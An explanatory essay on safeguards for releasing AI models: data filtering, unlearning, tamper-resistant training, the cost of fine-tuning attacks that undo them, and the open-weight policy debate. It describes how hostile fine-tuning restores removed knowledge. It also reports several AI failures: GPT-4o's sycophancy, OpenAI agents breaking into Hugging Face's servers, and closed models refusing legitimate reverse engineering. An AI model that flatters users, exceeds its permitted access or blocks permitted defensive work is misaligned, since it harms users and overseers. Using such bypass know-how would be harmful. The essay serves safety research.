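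O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subject. They report substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps, or about 305 million tokens, more than ten times what defences added after pretraining withstood. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same figures as the most training needed to recover the lost performance. On that reading, 10,000 steps is roughly the safeguard's limit.

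Even without filtering, the models would also have learned little dangerous knowledge. They were weaker than other open-weight models of their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original test and used the rest of its computing budget for filtering experiments. The result shows that filtering can prevent a small model from learning what it otherwise would have about a subject. It is less clear how well a filter of the same quality would work for a much larger model, which may learn more from the few documents the filter misses.

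Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers have filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be insulting or to try to fulfil a harmful request from almost any text, because neither requires precise facts, whereas detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. If it is right, a developer who filters still needs refusal training.

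### When the answer is in the prompt

A model that hasn't learned certain facts because they were filtered out of its training data can still understand them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was included.

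Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal signals when they relate to a forbidden subject, could reduce this weakness. Models with both safeguards answered poorly even when given the abstract. But none of the models withstood hostile fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that draws on a hundred papers, where much of the difficulty is knowing which papers matter and how they fit together. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of whether a large model that was not trained on a field, but has a search tool, can match one that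 was. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much protection filtering gives when a model can browse the web.

### Why the filter in gpt-oss did less

OpenAI also filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, with much weaker results. It reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. They removed both models' refusals so that the models would answer. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, which suggests that halving the data had not made it less capable there.

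Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". More hopefully, they inferred that if a model trained on half the biology text is about as good as one trained on all of it, an attacker who adds the missing text back may not gain much.

Halving the data at random is very different from removing a subject, because a fact that appears in 40 documents will still appear in about 20, which may be plenty for a large model. O'Brien's strict filter removed every document with two listed terms. The comparison with o4-mini tested only the halving, so it gives little information about OpenAI's hazard filters. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how developers do it, and complain that model documents often omit how much data the developer removed. An assessor who reads that a developer filtered its data should therefore ask how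 much it removed and how the model compares with an unfiltered one.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning is cheaper than pretraining a new model, and a developer can use it after a test has found a problem. The developer collects a "forget" set of examples on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set covering what the model should keep. In its simplest form, the developer then fine-tunes the model to minimise

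loss on the retain set − β × loss on the forget set

The minus sign reverses the usual direction of training, so each update makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. β is the weight given to forgetting relative to keeping the rest. Other methods, including circuit breaking, interfere with the model's internal signals on the forget set instead of raising the loss directly.

Under ordinary questioning, unlearning can look as good as filtering. On O'Brien's multiple-choice test, an unlearning method called circuit breaking suppressed the unwanted knowledge slightly better than filtering did. The team then fine-tuned the models on encyclopaedia text unrelated to the removed biology. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but the circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the biology knowledge came back. Since the new text could not have taught the model that biology, the knowledge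 must still have been in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who concluded that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and leaves them intact.

They also tried to replace knowledge with falsehoods by having another model write false versions of the dangerous documents and mixing these into the last part of pretraining. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The team suspects that text that sounded like biology, even when it was wrong, helped the models guess.

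### Training against a future attacker

Some developers assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model and prepare it for that. A common way to do so is to rehearse the attack during training:

1. Copy the model's current weights, θ.
2. Fine-tune the copy towards harm for a few steps, which gives new weights, θ′.
3. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage, and repeat.

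The quantity to minimise is then

ordinary loss at θ + λ × penalty at θ′

where λ sets how much weight the rehearsed attack gets. The penalty can be high when the attacked copy is harmful. Alternatively, it can be high when the attacked copy is still useful, so that anyone who trains the released model towards harm is likely to ruin it.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen such defences and found the same weakness in all of them. Each protects against a limited attack, such as a short rehearsal or a change in the weights up to a certain size, and nothing enforces the protection after release. Suppose a defence holds as long as the weights have moved less than 1 unit from where they started. If each hostile training step moves them 0.005 units in the same direction, the defence lasts 200 steps. The developer could have protected a wider region, but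 the attacker can respond by training for longer.

To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four open-weight models and ran the same attack for much longer than usual, at three training intensities. Harmfulness, which a grader scored from 0 to 1, rose in all 72 runs on defended models, by 0.372 on average. For one Llama model at the highest intensity, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version at 0.528.

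Every run showed a rise, but the smallest was only 0.022, so the defence largely held in some runs. One defence, VAA, kept a model called Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but it had reduced Zephyr's score on general tests from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. In some other runs, the attacker got a harmful model that had lost much of its general ability, which is a partial success for the defence. However, a determined attacker would adapt the attack to each defence, whereas Zloczower and colleagues varied only its training intensity and length.

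This erosion helps to explain why outsiders' tests give worse results than the inventors' own. According to Casper and colleagues, people who propose defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, while the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred training steps. A step usually processes several examples at once (eight in Zloczower's runs), so 300 steps would cover 2,400 examples. The gap is therefore smaller than it first looks, but it is still real. Zloczower and colleagues describe an earlier retest of two defences, RepNoise and TAR, in which changes as minor as a different random seed or training program overturned the inventors' conclusions. Inventors usually develop a defence against the same attack they later use to measure it, so a figure is more useful when it comes from an outsider who kept training until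 the defence failed.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Casper and colleagues suggested that methods of this kind might work better during pretraining than after it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens in their data, and pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one reversed step on the most medical part of the removed documents. This kept making the model worse at predicting medical text while it learned everything else.

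They then fine-tuned the models on medical research papers and counted how many tokens each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on all the data. The table gives the results for their largest models, which had about 1 billion weights.

| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with filtering documents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
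| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million weights to 13.5 times at 521 million. The suppressed models predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered ones. Unlearning after pretraining added little at any size, which matches O'Brien's experience.

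All these numbers are small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about as much text as fifteen novels, and 0.010% of what the model had read in pretraining. The attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran completely defeated every method in the table. They pretrained each model only once, and they do not claim that the trend continues in larger models or with hazardous subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi's figures can't be compared directly with O'Brien's 305 million tokens, because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers. Some of that skill is familiarity with the vocabulary and style, which a model can probably pick up quickly. The DETER result is good evidence that suppression adds to filtering, but it doesn't show how long either would keep a particular dangerous skill out of a model.

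### From training steps to dollars

Steps and tokens mean little to someone who has to judge whether an attacker could afford them. A standard approximation converts them into computing:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For each token, the model uses every weight in about two arithmetic operations to produce its output, and working out the gradient takes about four more. For O'Brien's longest attack on a model with 6.9 billion weights, this gives

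6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. At that rate, the attack would take about 10.5 processor-hours and cost $42 at their price of $4 an hour.

Based on the running times O'Brien and colleagues reported for a newer processor, the same attack would take close to 10 hours and cost close to $50. They also found that their pretraining took about 8.3 operations per weight per token rather than 6, mostly because they saved memory by repeating some calculations. Using 8.3 gives an estimated cost of $58. These corrections don't change the conclusion. The attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss had a budget in the millions of dollars.

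The ten-thousand-step attack used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining, because each step covered about 30,000 tokens. Even so, it was much longer than the attacks that defeated earlier defences, which took dozens or hundreds of steps. By the same calculation for DETER, undoing filtering would take about 2 seconds on one processor, and undoing filtering with suppression would take less than 40 seconds and cost about 4 cents. This twentyfold improvement is impressive as research, but both times are too short to make a practical difference to an attacker.

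Larger models cost more to retrain. Retraining a model ten times the size of O'Brien's on the same number of tokens would cost about $420. If the larger model also needed ten times as many tokens, retraining would cost $4,200, which might discourage a casual individual with little money but not a funded group.

The calculation leaves out the cost of getting the data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with an existing collection of documents, whose creators reported spending more than $200,000 to make it along with related datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker starting from nothing might spend tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than their harmless substitute. If the data cost $50,000 and the computing $42, computing would be less than 0.1% of the total. Doubling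 the training steps would then add almost nothing to the cost, unless the extra steps needed new text instead of reusing the old.

This may be the best argument for filtering, because an attacker has to find the missing knowledge, while attacking a refusal-trained model takes only enough examples to change its behaviour. It is also a reason to guard the removed documents, which are a ready-made training set. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but kept those documents private. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the *Deep Ignorance* team, caution that attacks lasting thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much of a barrier the data would be.

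### A genome model without some viruses

In biology, data left out of training can be easy to get. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, hoping this would make the model of little use for designing or altering such viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses Evo 2 as its main test case because of this exclusion, and describes ways to measure whether fine-tuning on the missing kind of sequence restores the ability.

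Maiwald and colleagues report that in 2025 Black and colleagues improved some of Evo 2's dual-use capabilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that had been excluded from its original training data. So the exclusion did not prevent later learning. But nobody had an otherwise identical Evo 2 whose original training included those genomes, so the experiment couldn't show how much the exclusion had reduced the model's capabilities, or how much of that reduction the fine-tuning reversed.

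Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, filled this gap with a different kind of biological model. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. One of their tests compared each model's predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered the average correlation between the two by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for other proteins. Most of the drop came from one family of viruses, and filtering made almost no difference for some other families.

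Filtering worked better on larger models. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions for viral proteins only 36% as much with filtering as without it. For non-viral proteins, the figure was 99%. This is encouraging for developers who worry that a large enough model will infer what was filtered out.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on the removed viral proteins restored performance at every size. Larger models needed more computation to recover. By the most demanding measure, recovery took about 4 to 5 × 10¹⁸ operations at 650 million weights and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion. Even the higher figure comes to only 20 processor-hours, or $79. The retrained models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but by far too little to deter an attacker.

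These were protein models, so the price for Evo 2 may differ. Still, the study is the best available evidence on whether such exclusions last. The exclusions limit what someone can do with the released model, but they don't stop a person who has the sequences, some machine learning skill and about $80. Biologists share sequences in databases for others to use, so obtaining data is a much weaker barrier here than it is for expert-written text.

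### What else the model loses

O'Brien's strict filter lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 44.9% to 43.2%. A gentler version, which used the classifier in the last part of pretraining, scored 44.8%. These losses are small, but many of the removed documents were harmless, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

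Removing a subject from a model weakens it more on closely related subjects than on distant ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, the loss on biology questions rose about a third as much as the loss on medical questions, although they wanted to keep biology. Compared with filtering alone, suppression made the model much worse at medicine but only a little worse at biology, so it was more selective. Even perfect selectivity would not help a vaccine researcher, whose work may depend on the knowledge that a developer wants to remove. The drug company's toxicity model had the same problem, since its knowledge of poisons kept patients safe.

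Cybersecurity may be the hardest field to filter. Repairing software and attacking it draw on the same knowledge, and the code that teaches a model to write good programs also contains many flaws. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities so closely tied to useful ones. A filter strict enough to make a model useless to attackers would probably also make it a poor programmer, and few developers would accept that because programming is one of the main things they sell.

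A developer that keeps control of its model can avoid some of these losses. Filtered models can still use information in the prompt, which is a weakness when anyone can download the weights, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that this ability could be useful in a closed model. The developer could train the model without the dangerous knowledge and put it in a separate database that the model consults only for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe work by other researchers that confines the knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The developer can then delete that part from the version it releases widely and keep the complete model for trusted users.

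## Choosing how far to release the model

Once a developer gives up control of a model, it can no longer reserve dangerous knowledge for trusted users. The form of release determines how much control the developer keeps. There are at least five common forms, although people usually describe the choice as open or closed.

| Form of release | What users can change | What the developer can see | What the developer can withdraw |
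|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff can change anything; outsiders have no access | All use, since it happens on the developer's computers | The whole model |
| Partner programme, for organisations the developer has chosen | Their requests and instructions, plus whatever the contract allows | Requests and answers, within the contract's limits | One partner's access, or the whole model |
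| Public service, for anyone with an account | Their requests and instructions | Requests and answers, within its privacy promises | An account, a version or the whole model |
| Fine-tuning service | The model's behaviour, by training a private version on their own data | The training data, requests and answers | The private version, the account or the whole model |
| Downloadable weights | Everything, including the safeguards | Download counts and whatever users publish | Its own hosting and support, but no existing copy |

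The third column shows the most a developer could see. A company that promises not to keep its customers' requests will see less. The largest change comes when people can download the weights, because the model then runs on their machines.

A licence does little to restore the control a developer loses by releasing a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

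Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe either. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing open models. The programmer who blogs as antirez expects the first serious AI incident to happen similarly, inside a leading laboratory testing a new model. The table compares how much control a developer has over a release, but a developer with full control can still make a mistake.

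### A fault that lasted five days

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show how much the form of release matters once something goes wrong. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update, but it can't recall the gpt-oss weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable for GPT-4o. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was too eager to please, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

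The fault therefore reached users for about five days. If a fault does a steady amount of damage, then

total harm = harm per day × number of days

and the developer of a closed model controls the number of days. If people went on using a faulty open-weight model at the same rate for two years, the same fault would do 146 times as much harm. Use usually falls as newer models appear, so the real multiple would be smaller, but the developer could do little to reduce it.

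When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it said in the model card that determined attackers could train the model for harm "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". OpenAI could publish a corrected version, and well-meaning users would probably switch to it, but anyone who wanted to exploit the fault would keep the old one. Being unable to recall a model is therefore a bigger problem for deliberate misuse than for ordinary defects.

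Withdrawing a closed model also has limits. The rollback stopped GPT-4o from giving more bad advice, but it didn't help anyone who had already acted on that advice over the weekend.

### The case for opening the weights

In July 2026 the American government was considering action against Chinese open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just shown Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, shared an open letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that 25 companies had signed it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the full text, lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August.

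The letter and its allies make several separate arguments, and some are much harder to answer than others.

Research may be the easiest reason to defend for releasing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Much of the knowledge about tampering also comes from studies of open-weight models, including the test of 21 models described earlier. Outsiders need the developer's permission to study a closed model. Even for an open model, METR had to accept a nondisclosure agreement to review OpenAI's tests.

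Privacy is another strong argument for open release. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to anyone. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, considers open models important for regulated work, authorised security testing and analysing sensitive data. A closed service can promise confidentiality, but customers have to trust that promise, and the developer has to see some of what they do to watch for misuse.

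On competition, the letter argues that companies can use cheap specialised models for everyday tasks, pay for the most capable ones only when they need them, and change supplier without losing what they have built. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the benefit well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they had to infer it from related figures, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run.

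LeCun cares most about dispersing power. He told TIME that AI assistants will eventually supply our whole "information diet", and that people need a choice of assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press. After leaving Meta, he repeated the argument in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). He said every AI system is biased, so it is dangerous for a handful of American and Chinese companies to stand between people and information. Most countries can't build a leading model alone, but they could adapt a shared one to their own languages and values. He called limits on access "medieval obscurantism" and compared them to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century.

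*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives figures for that dependence. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that anyone can rent), and only 30 of those countries offer the processors that AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 regions with these processors, and the rest of the world has 52. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that downloading a trained model is one of the few ways countries without this equipment can have their own AI. If richer countries restrict open weights and offer no supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to informal channels, smuggled chips and foreign providers that nobody audits. Restriction could then leave governments knowing less about how people use AI without making its use safer.

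The last argument is about defence. The letter says that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "access to models with comparable capabilities", and that many independent teams will find more weaknesses than one company can. LeCun makes a bolder version of this argument, "my good AI against your bad AI". He favours opening AI as widely as possible so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind".

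### The case for restriction

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He also thought it pointless to forbid American businesses to use Chinese models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to plan attacks.

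His objections concern models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Once people have downloaded such a model, it is very hard to apply safeguards or monitor its use, and nobody can withdraw it. He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He fears that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. But protecting a population takes years even when things go well, and his example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

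A recent case illustrates the monitoring argument. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered people using its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the service Claude runs on. It could not have examined requests or closed accounts if those people had been running downloaded weights.

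Other companies share the worry about biology. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reports that the three chief executives wrote to Congress in June asking for more safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons. About seven weeks later, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the open-weights letter. The two positions are compatible, since by signing the July letter the companies also accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

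The list of signatures is poor evidence about safety because both sides have a financial interest in what they argue. Closed-model companies stand to gain from scrutiny of open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warn that safety rules could entrench the largest firms. On the other side, Nvidia sells the processors on which people run downloaded models.

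Amodei's position and the letter's are closer than the headlines suggest. He wants mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities. The letter calls for avoiding "premature restrictions" and tying protections to demonstrated harms. The two positions would conflict over a model whose test results were worrying or unclear. Amodei's post doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, but if its developer could not then publish the weights, the test would amount to a ban on releasing that model openly. The letter's standard has the opposite weakness, because harm might be demonstrated only after the weights had spread.

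### Whether equal tools favour the defender

LeCun expects "smarter, good AIs" to take the bad ones down, which goes further than the letter's call for comparable tools. Publishing weights gives everyone the same model on the same day, so any advantage for defenders has to come from elsewhere, such as more computers, more people or legal powers. TIME's interviewer raised a similar point, that police and armies would lose their monopoly on force in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that anyone in the United States can buy a gun, but the interviewer did not find this reassuring.

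Timing matters as well as strength. Let *L* be the defenders' head start with a new capability, *A* the time attackers need to turn it into an attack, and *D* the time defenders need to build and distribute protection. Protection arrives in time if

*D* < *L* + *A*

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers need two months to exploit a new kind of software flaw and defenders need one month to repair it. The defenders finish first even without a head start. Now suppose that a biological attack takes six months to prepare and a vaccine takes 24 months to develop, make and deliver. Defenders would need a head start of more than 18 months, but publishing the weights to everyone at once gives them no head start.

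LeCun could reply that openness speeds up research and so shortens *D*. This argument is much more convincing for cybersecurity than for biology. Openness may shorten *D* in software, although many organisations install patches late, which lengthens it again. For a vaccine, much of the delay comes from trials, manufacturing and delivery, where a better model helps less.

One cybersecurity case strongly supports the letter. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead, as CBS News reports. A closed developer could avoid this by giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions, but it would have to approve them before an emergency.

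The evidence on biology is incomplete. The record of past vaccines supports Amodei's claim that defence is slow. His claim that a model could make attack quick is a forecast, and the laboratory trial with novices and mid-2025 models can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The absence of such misuse is at least some evidence that the models released up to then were less dangerous than the most worried people had feared.

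LeCun's comparison with the printing press fits older models better than current ones, because a press can spread instructions for breaking into a computer but can't carry them out. In his 2026 speech, he still described language models mainly as stores of knowledge, except in coding and mathematics, where he said they can invent new things to some extent. Cyberattacks depend on coding, so this exception covers one of the two main dangers under discussion.

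### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Gomes bases his claim that restriction displaces risk largely on evidence from other kinds of restriction. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had forbidden. These cases show that people evade rules when they want something badly enough, but not what happens when a developer keeps a dangerous model closed, since someone would have to steal the weights before anyone could smuggle them.

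The effect of displacement also depends on what people switch to. If someone who can't download the strongest model uses one that is just as good but less well supervised, the risk grows, whereas a much weaker substitute may lower it even though nobody is watching. The release decision therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones and on what other developers do. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to open. A single developer's restraint may then achieve little, which gives Amodei a reason to want the same tests for everyone. He accepts that the tests would have to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it serves China's interests too.

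Gomes's claim covers only restriction "without governed alternatives". He expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more activity open to audit, though not that of people trying to avoid oversight. He would prefer to distribute weights widely and put the controls in the processors, which would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and check in regularly with an authority. Most processors already in use lack these features and will keep running for years, so his proposal doesn't help a developer who has to decide now.

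The size of the best models also weakens the argument that open release disperses power. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published on 27 July, has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model up to then, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). At one byte each, the weights would fill the memory of 35 processors with 80 gigabytes apiece. A country that lacks such equipment can use small open models, as Gomes suggests, but it would have to rent foreign computers to run Kimi K3 and would depend on someone else to release the next large model. The cost is also an obstacle to a lone attacker, unless they can afford to rent the computers.

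### Releasing in stages

A developer that wants the benefits of openness can release its model in stages. It might start with its own staff, then add a few partners, then offer a public service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming has turned up. Casper and colleagues recommend this because each stage lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans while it still can. Staging can also give defenders the head start, *L*, that they don't get when everyone receives the weights on the same day. For example, security teams could use a model to repair software for some months before attackers had it.

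A developer can use a fine-tuning service to test what might happen if it published the model's weights. Companies running these services normally block harmful training data. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer preparing an open release would typically leave the data unrestricted, to see how people would misuse the model when nobody can stop them. The fine-tuned versions stay on the developer's servers, where it can study and delete them.

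Three technical methods would give users part of what an open release offers, but each has serious drawbacks:

- **Split deployment.** Users download some layers of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its server. The two halves have to exchange signals for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and nobody knows well how much harder this becomes when the model or the hidden part is larger.
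- **Hardware locking.** The model runs only on particular secure machines, which many smaller developers and users can't afford.
- **Homomorphic encryption.** The developer publishes an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing systems can manage tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the larger gpt-oss model has.

Staged release seems to be rare, though some developers may do it without reporting it. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of the most downloaded language models of 2025, one from each of ten developers, and found no mention of a staged deployment.

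A release stage is useful only if the people running it look for the right thing. A trial that counts how often users approve of an answer is a poor way to find a fault that users enjoy. Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested it with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of them checked for excessive flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the measured results look good.

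### A worked decision

A developer must also decide how long to wait. The figures in the following example are invented, and the units could be any that measure benefit and harm on one scale.

A developer can publish a model's weights or offer the model as a closed service. Publishing would bring 0.3 more units of benefit a month, but there is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden danger which would cause 20 units of harm if the weights were public. A three-month closed trial would reveal the danger, and the developer would then prevent the harm. Waiting gives up 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 units of benefit and prevents an expected 5% × 20 = 1.0 unit of harm, so the developer should wait, though the advantage is only 0.1 units.

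In general, let *g* be the monthly benefit of openness, *T* the length of the trial in months, *p* the chance of the danger, *H* the harm and *d* the chance that the trial detects it. Waiting is better if

*d* × *p* × *H* > *g* × *T*

The original figures assume that *d* is 100%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Waiting saves | Waiting costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
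| Original figures | 1.0 | 0.9 | Wait |
| The trial detects the danger 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.9 | Open now |
| The chance of the danger is 4% | 0.8 | 0.9 | Open now |
| Half the harm would happen anyway, through other models | 0.5 | 0.9 | Open now |
| Openness brings 0.4 units a month | 1.0 | 1.2 | Open now |
| The harm is 200 units | 10.0 | 0.9 | Wait |

The decision changes if *d* falls below 90%, and *d* is the assumption most open to doubt. GPT-4o's trial missed a fault that became obvious within days of the full launch, and a trial whose users all mean well might easily miss a danger that only a skilled attacker would find. The assumption about other models is also complicated, because if similar open models already exist, publishing another adds less risk but probably less benefit too.

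A large enough harm can outweigh all of this. If the harm were 200 units, a trial that caught the danger only one time in ten would still save 1.0 unit and be worth running. People who think the worst outcome is a wave of fraud will therefore reach different decisions from people who think it is a pandemic, even if they use the same formula and agree on every other number.

The developer can also choose a shorter trial. Suppose each month of testing has a 50% chance of revealing the danger if earlier months missed it. The chance of detection is then 50% after one month, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. Allowing for the losses from waiting, a one-month trial gains 0.2 units, a two-month trial gains 0.15 and a three-month trial loses 0.025. A longer trial would be better if a danger takes longer to appear, for example because partners need time to learn what the model can do.

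The example also assumes the developer can immediately repair any danger it finds. If the repair takes *m* more months, during which the weights stay private, finding the danger saves 20 − 0.3*m* units instead of 20. With the original figures, waiting is no longer worthwhile if a repair takes longer than about seven months. If the danger comes from knowledge the model learned in pretraining, the repair may require training a new model. A developer should therefore work out before the trial what it could do about each danger it might find.

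## Deciding who may use a restricted capability

While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can let some people use more of it than others. Tiered access means giving users different levels of one capability according to who they are and what they need. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI adopted it for models that are very good at breaking into computers. The procedure has five steps:

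1. Define the restricted tasks precisely enough for a reviewer or a program to recognise them.
2. Check who an applicant is and what they want the capability for.
3. Grant the least access that serves that purpose.
4. Monitor what the person does with it.
5. Withdraw access from anyone who breaks the terms.

### What a developer can learn about intentions

A defender and an attacker can make the same request, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A developer can therefore use a list of restricted tasks to identify when it needs to know who is asking. For some tasks, the user's identity makes no difference. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails) and the mass destruction of data for every user, however well vetted.

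A passport and a live selfie are good evidence of someone's name. They make a ban harder to evade and give the police a lead, which may deter people who fear prosecution. But they identify the owner of an account, who may not be the person using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The criminals stole a key, a password that lets a program use the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic now makes members of its cyber programme replace these keys at least every seven days, so the same theft would give a week's use at most.

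Applicants describe their work to show their purpose, and those who want to carry out test attacks also send certificates, test reports or public research. This material is stronger evidence of skill and a real job than of good intentions, because a skilled professional can have bad ones. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker had the kind of record that a reviewer would count in an applicant's favour.

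Limiting access doesn't require a judgement about intentions, so it still reduces the harm when an earlier check has failed. Monitoring gives better evidence than any application form because it covers what people do. Someone can still spread a harmful project over many requests that each look innocent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes widening the context that the company's monitors consider for high-risk users. Withdrawing access prevents further requests, but the person still knows about any software flaws they have already found.

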